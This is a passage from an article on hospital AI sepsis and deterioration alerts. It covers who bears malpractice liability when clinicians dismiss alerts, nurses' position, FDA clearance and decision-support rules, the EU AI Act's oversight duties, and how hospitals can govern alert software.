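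A follow-up study, which Penn State announced in March 2026, used the case of a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain that AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, before and after seeing the AI result, than when the radiologist had read it only once.

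For ward alerts, these results suggest that a dismissal looks worse in court without evidence that the clinician took a second look. They also suggest that jurors should be told the alert's error rate. Only 11.7% of TREWS's flags were correct in the clearance study, and a juror who knows this may judge a dismissed flag differently from one who assumes the software is usually right.

But mock jurors read a short case about one patient, which leaves out the dozens of false alarms that came before. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) also note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors. An expert may already know that most sepsis alerts are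 false, without anyone having to prove it.

If clinicians believe that rejecting an alert is legally riskier than following it, they have a reason to order tests and antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared the legal consequences of disagreeing with suicide-prediction software after talking to a patient it had flagged. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

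### Must the clinician always answer?

Many clinicians think the final responsibility is theirs. In the studies that Draeger and colleagues reviewed, staff saw sepsis alerts as an addition to their own work and thought the clinician was responsible for the decision. One of the ten physicians in the 2025 interviews for *It's still 100% on me* said, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me." Physicians in that study also wanted the design of AI tools to make this responsibility clear to users.

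There are good reasons for this view. The clinician can see a catheter, feel that the patient's skin is cold and ask how he is, and the record may contain none of this. A team is also less likely to neglect an alert if one person is always responsible for it. And an injured patient can get an explanation from a doctor but not from a model.

The main objection is that the clinician often has the least control over the system. A nurse who receives an alert did not choose its threshold, may not know what set it off, and had no say in how many patients she has that night. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

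An experiment with 199 US participants suggests that this can happen when jurors assign blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for two accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system, and the system itself. About a third gave the AI system some of the blame. Participants then learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again. The AI system's share often moved to the victim and the user.

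In a hospital, the victim would be the patient and the user would be the nurse. The experiment did not involve hospital alerts, and the shift towards the victim may be smaller there because patients have little influence over how staff respond to an alert. The shift towards the user is more worrying, because the hospital and the developer are better placed than the nurse to prevent the next failure.

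Liability also affects how doctors and developers behave. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a theoretical study, models a doctor who decides how much to use an AI tool and a company that decides how much to invest in its accuracy. At intermediate levels of liability, the doctor may use the tool too little for fear of being sued. At high levels, the company has a stronger incentive to improve the tool, and the doctor may then rely on it too much. The model is simplified, but it gives reason to doubt that heavier penalties for doctors would steadily improve their use of alerts.

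The most defensible way to divide responsibility is by what each party controls. The clinician should be responsible for what she did with the information and time she had, the hospital for whether she had enough of both, and the developer for whether its claims about the model were true. A hospital that investigates only the last person to handle the alert will learn little about its own part or the developer's.

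### Why nurses are in the hardest position

Nurses often have to respond to every alert without the power to order treatment, change the threshold or switch the alert off. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, though this is one nurse's estimate. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser responded that its tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems.

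Nurses who disagree with an alert can be at fault whether or not they follow it. US nurses have a professional duty to question an order they believe is unsafe, so following one is not a complete defence. But refusing an order can look like insubordination, as it did at first in Hart's case. He was fortunate that a physician was close enough to hear the argument. Draeger and colleagues found that sepsis treatment was also slowed when nurses wanted to act but depended on physicians' orders or were unsure about the chain of command.

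Two written rules would help. The first would let any nurse who has examined the patient pause a treatment prompted by an alert, provided the nurse calls a named physician at once. The second, which some staff in Draeger and colleagues' review also suggested, would let nurses take low-risk steps, such as repeating vital signs or taking blood, without waiting for an order.

Nurses also need a say before an alert system launches. UC Davis Health introduced BioButton, a wearable chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beforehand, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management. She says managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond or how the sensor would work on different body types.

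Managers told the nurses that the sensor could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, and that the sensor could not detect earlier signs such as slurred speech. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot of about a year, because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The hospital could have found some of these problems with less effort through the nurses' questions.

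### What the FDA requires

Whether the FDA regulates an alert depends largely on how urgent it is. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's current interpretation of this exemption is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the changes from the 2022 version as incremental.

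Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
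4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA generally regards ward alert software as a medical device. One example it lists is software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sends an alert, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Another is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to identify deterioration. The FDA reasons that in an emergency, clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more likely to over-rely on it.

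The FDA regulates some longer-term predictions less strictly. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, provided the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA considers it a device and intends to oversee it. The FDA also counts some outpatient software as a device, such as software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings.

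Several early warning tools besides the Rothman Index now have clearance. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists two products in the FDA's category for sepsis software. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* gives eCART's clearance date. The intensive-care entry comes from a separate FDA clearance letter (2026).

| Product | Use | FDA decision |
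|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore (Prenosis) | A single sepsis estimate after a clinician orders a blood culture | 2 April 2024 |
| eCARTv5 (AgileMD) | Deterioration in ward patients | 21 June 2024 |
| Etiometry Platform, latest version | Intensive-care risk indices, such as inadequate oxygen delivery, but not alarms | 3 April 2026 |
| TREWS (Bayesian Health) | Continuous sepsis monitoring of adults in hospital | 30 April 2026 |

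CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* identifies the Bayesian Health product as TREWS. The Prenosis product came two years earlier, but it makes one prediction for a patient when a clinician already suspects sepsis. TREWS monitors every adult, which is closer to what most hospitals mean by early warning.

Many US hospitals have used Epic's sepsis model, but it is not in the FDA's sepsis category. FDA guidance sets out where the agency intends to focus its oversight and is not legally binding. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a widely used alert.

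Clearance is also weaker evidence than it may sound. Bayesian Health had to show that TREWS was "substantially equivalent" to the Prenosis product, not that it saved lives. In the clearance study of 7,732 hospital visits, the company aimed to show that sensitivity and specificity were both above 80%, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Sensitivity was 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%), which missed the target, while specificity met it at 89.5%. The FDA cleared TREWS on its overall performance, taking into account that only about 3% of these patients had sepsis, whereas the Prenosis product is for patients already suspected of having it.

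Medical AI often lacks data on patient outcomes. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

The FDA regulates urgent alerts partly because clinicians may not have time to review the reasoning behind them. Yet under the clearance terms for both sepsis products, clinicians should not use either one as the "sole basis" for judging whether a patient has sepsis, and Etiometry's warnings similarly rule out decisions based only on its indices. This is sound advice, because examining the patient can reveal information the software lacks. But it protects patients only if the hospital gives staff time for that examination, and the FDA does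 not set hospital staffing levels.

### Europe's oversight duties and US accreditation guidance

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the people who use the software. Developers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

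If a hospital assigns a ward nurse to oversee an alert but forbids her to depart from its protocol, it would be hard to argue that she has the authority the Act requires.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, including emergency triage of patients. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and will probably cover most ward alerts. Until then, European hospitals must still follow medical device law and their national negligence rules.

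In the United States, accreditation bodies can influence what hospitals do with alerts after buying them. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends formal governance, local testing, ongoing monitoring, bias checks, staff training, and confidential reporting of safety incidents. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it alone, but a patient's lawyer could still cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital would do.

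### How a hospital can take responsibility for an alert

Every alert needs a named owner, one person who can change its threshold, pause it and answer questions about it. A senior nurse or physician who works with the flagged patients is a better choice than the IT department, which can repair the software but cannot judge whether it helps. The owner also needs a deputy, because the model can fail when the owner is off duty. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, advises hospitals to consult nurses before doctors and, if they disagree, to "believe the nurse".

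Before launch, the hospital can run the model without showing clinicians its alerts, then compare its flags with what happened to the patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 250 patients with sepsis. If 3% of patients have sepsis, that means about 8,200 visits, which would take more than a year at a hospital with 20 suitable visits a day. Small hospitals could pool their results or accept a less precise estimate, but should then watch the alert more closely after launch.

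A list of four or five options is enough for staff to record why they dismissed an alert, such as "examined, no concern", "already being treated", "expected for this patient", "wrong data" and "unable to assess now". "Unable to assess now" is the most useful for assigning responsibility. If nurses choose it for a fifth of alerts on night shifts, the hospital has evidence of a staffing problem before a patient comes to harm. Staff will choose it honestly only if managers don't use the answers to discipline them.

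After launch, the owner should review the number of alerts, the time until someone examines the patient, the share of correct alerts, and every serious deterioration that the software missed. Breaking these figures down by race, sex and ward can reveal problems that don't show in the overall average. Bayesian Health's clearance includes a plan to monitor TREWS and tell users how well it performs, but a company that looks at many hospitals may not notice that one ward has stopped recording breathing rates. US hospitals must also report to the FDA and the manufacturer any death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, so someone has to recognise that the device could be the alert software.

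A hospital can switch off an alert more easily if it has agreed the conditions for doing so in advance. For example, it might decide to withdraw an alert after six months if staff already knew about nearly every patient it correctly flagged. The BioButton case shows that a hospital can stop using a product even after calling it "transformational". Wards also need to keep taking ordinary observations so that patients are still monitored if the software is switched off.

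A review of Hart's case under these rules would cover the protocol as well as whether he was right to refuse. So that the next nurse doesn't have to defy a supervisor to keep a patient safe, the alert's owner could change the protocol to require an examination first after a sepsis flag, and a check for dialysis before anyone orders a large volume of fluid.
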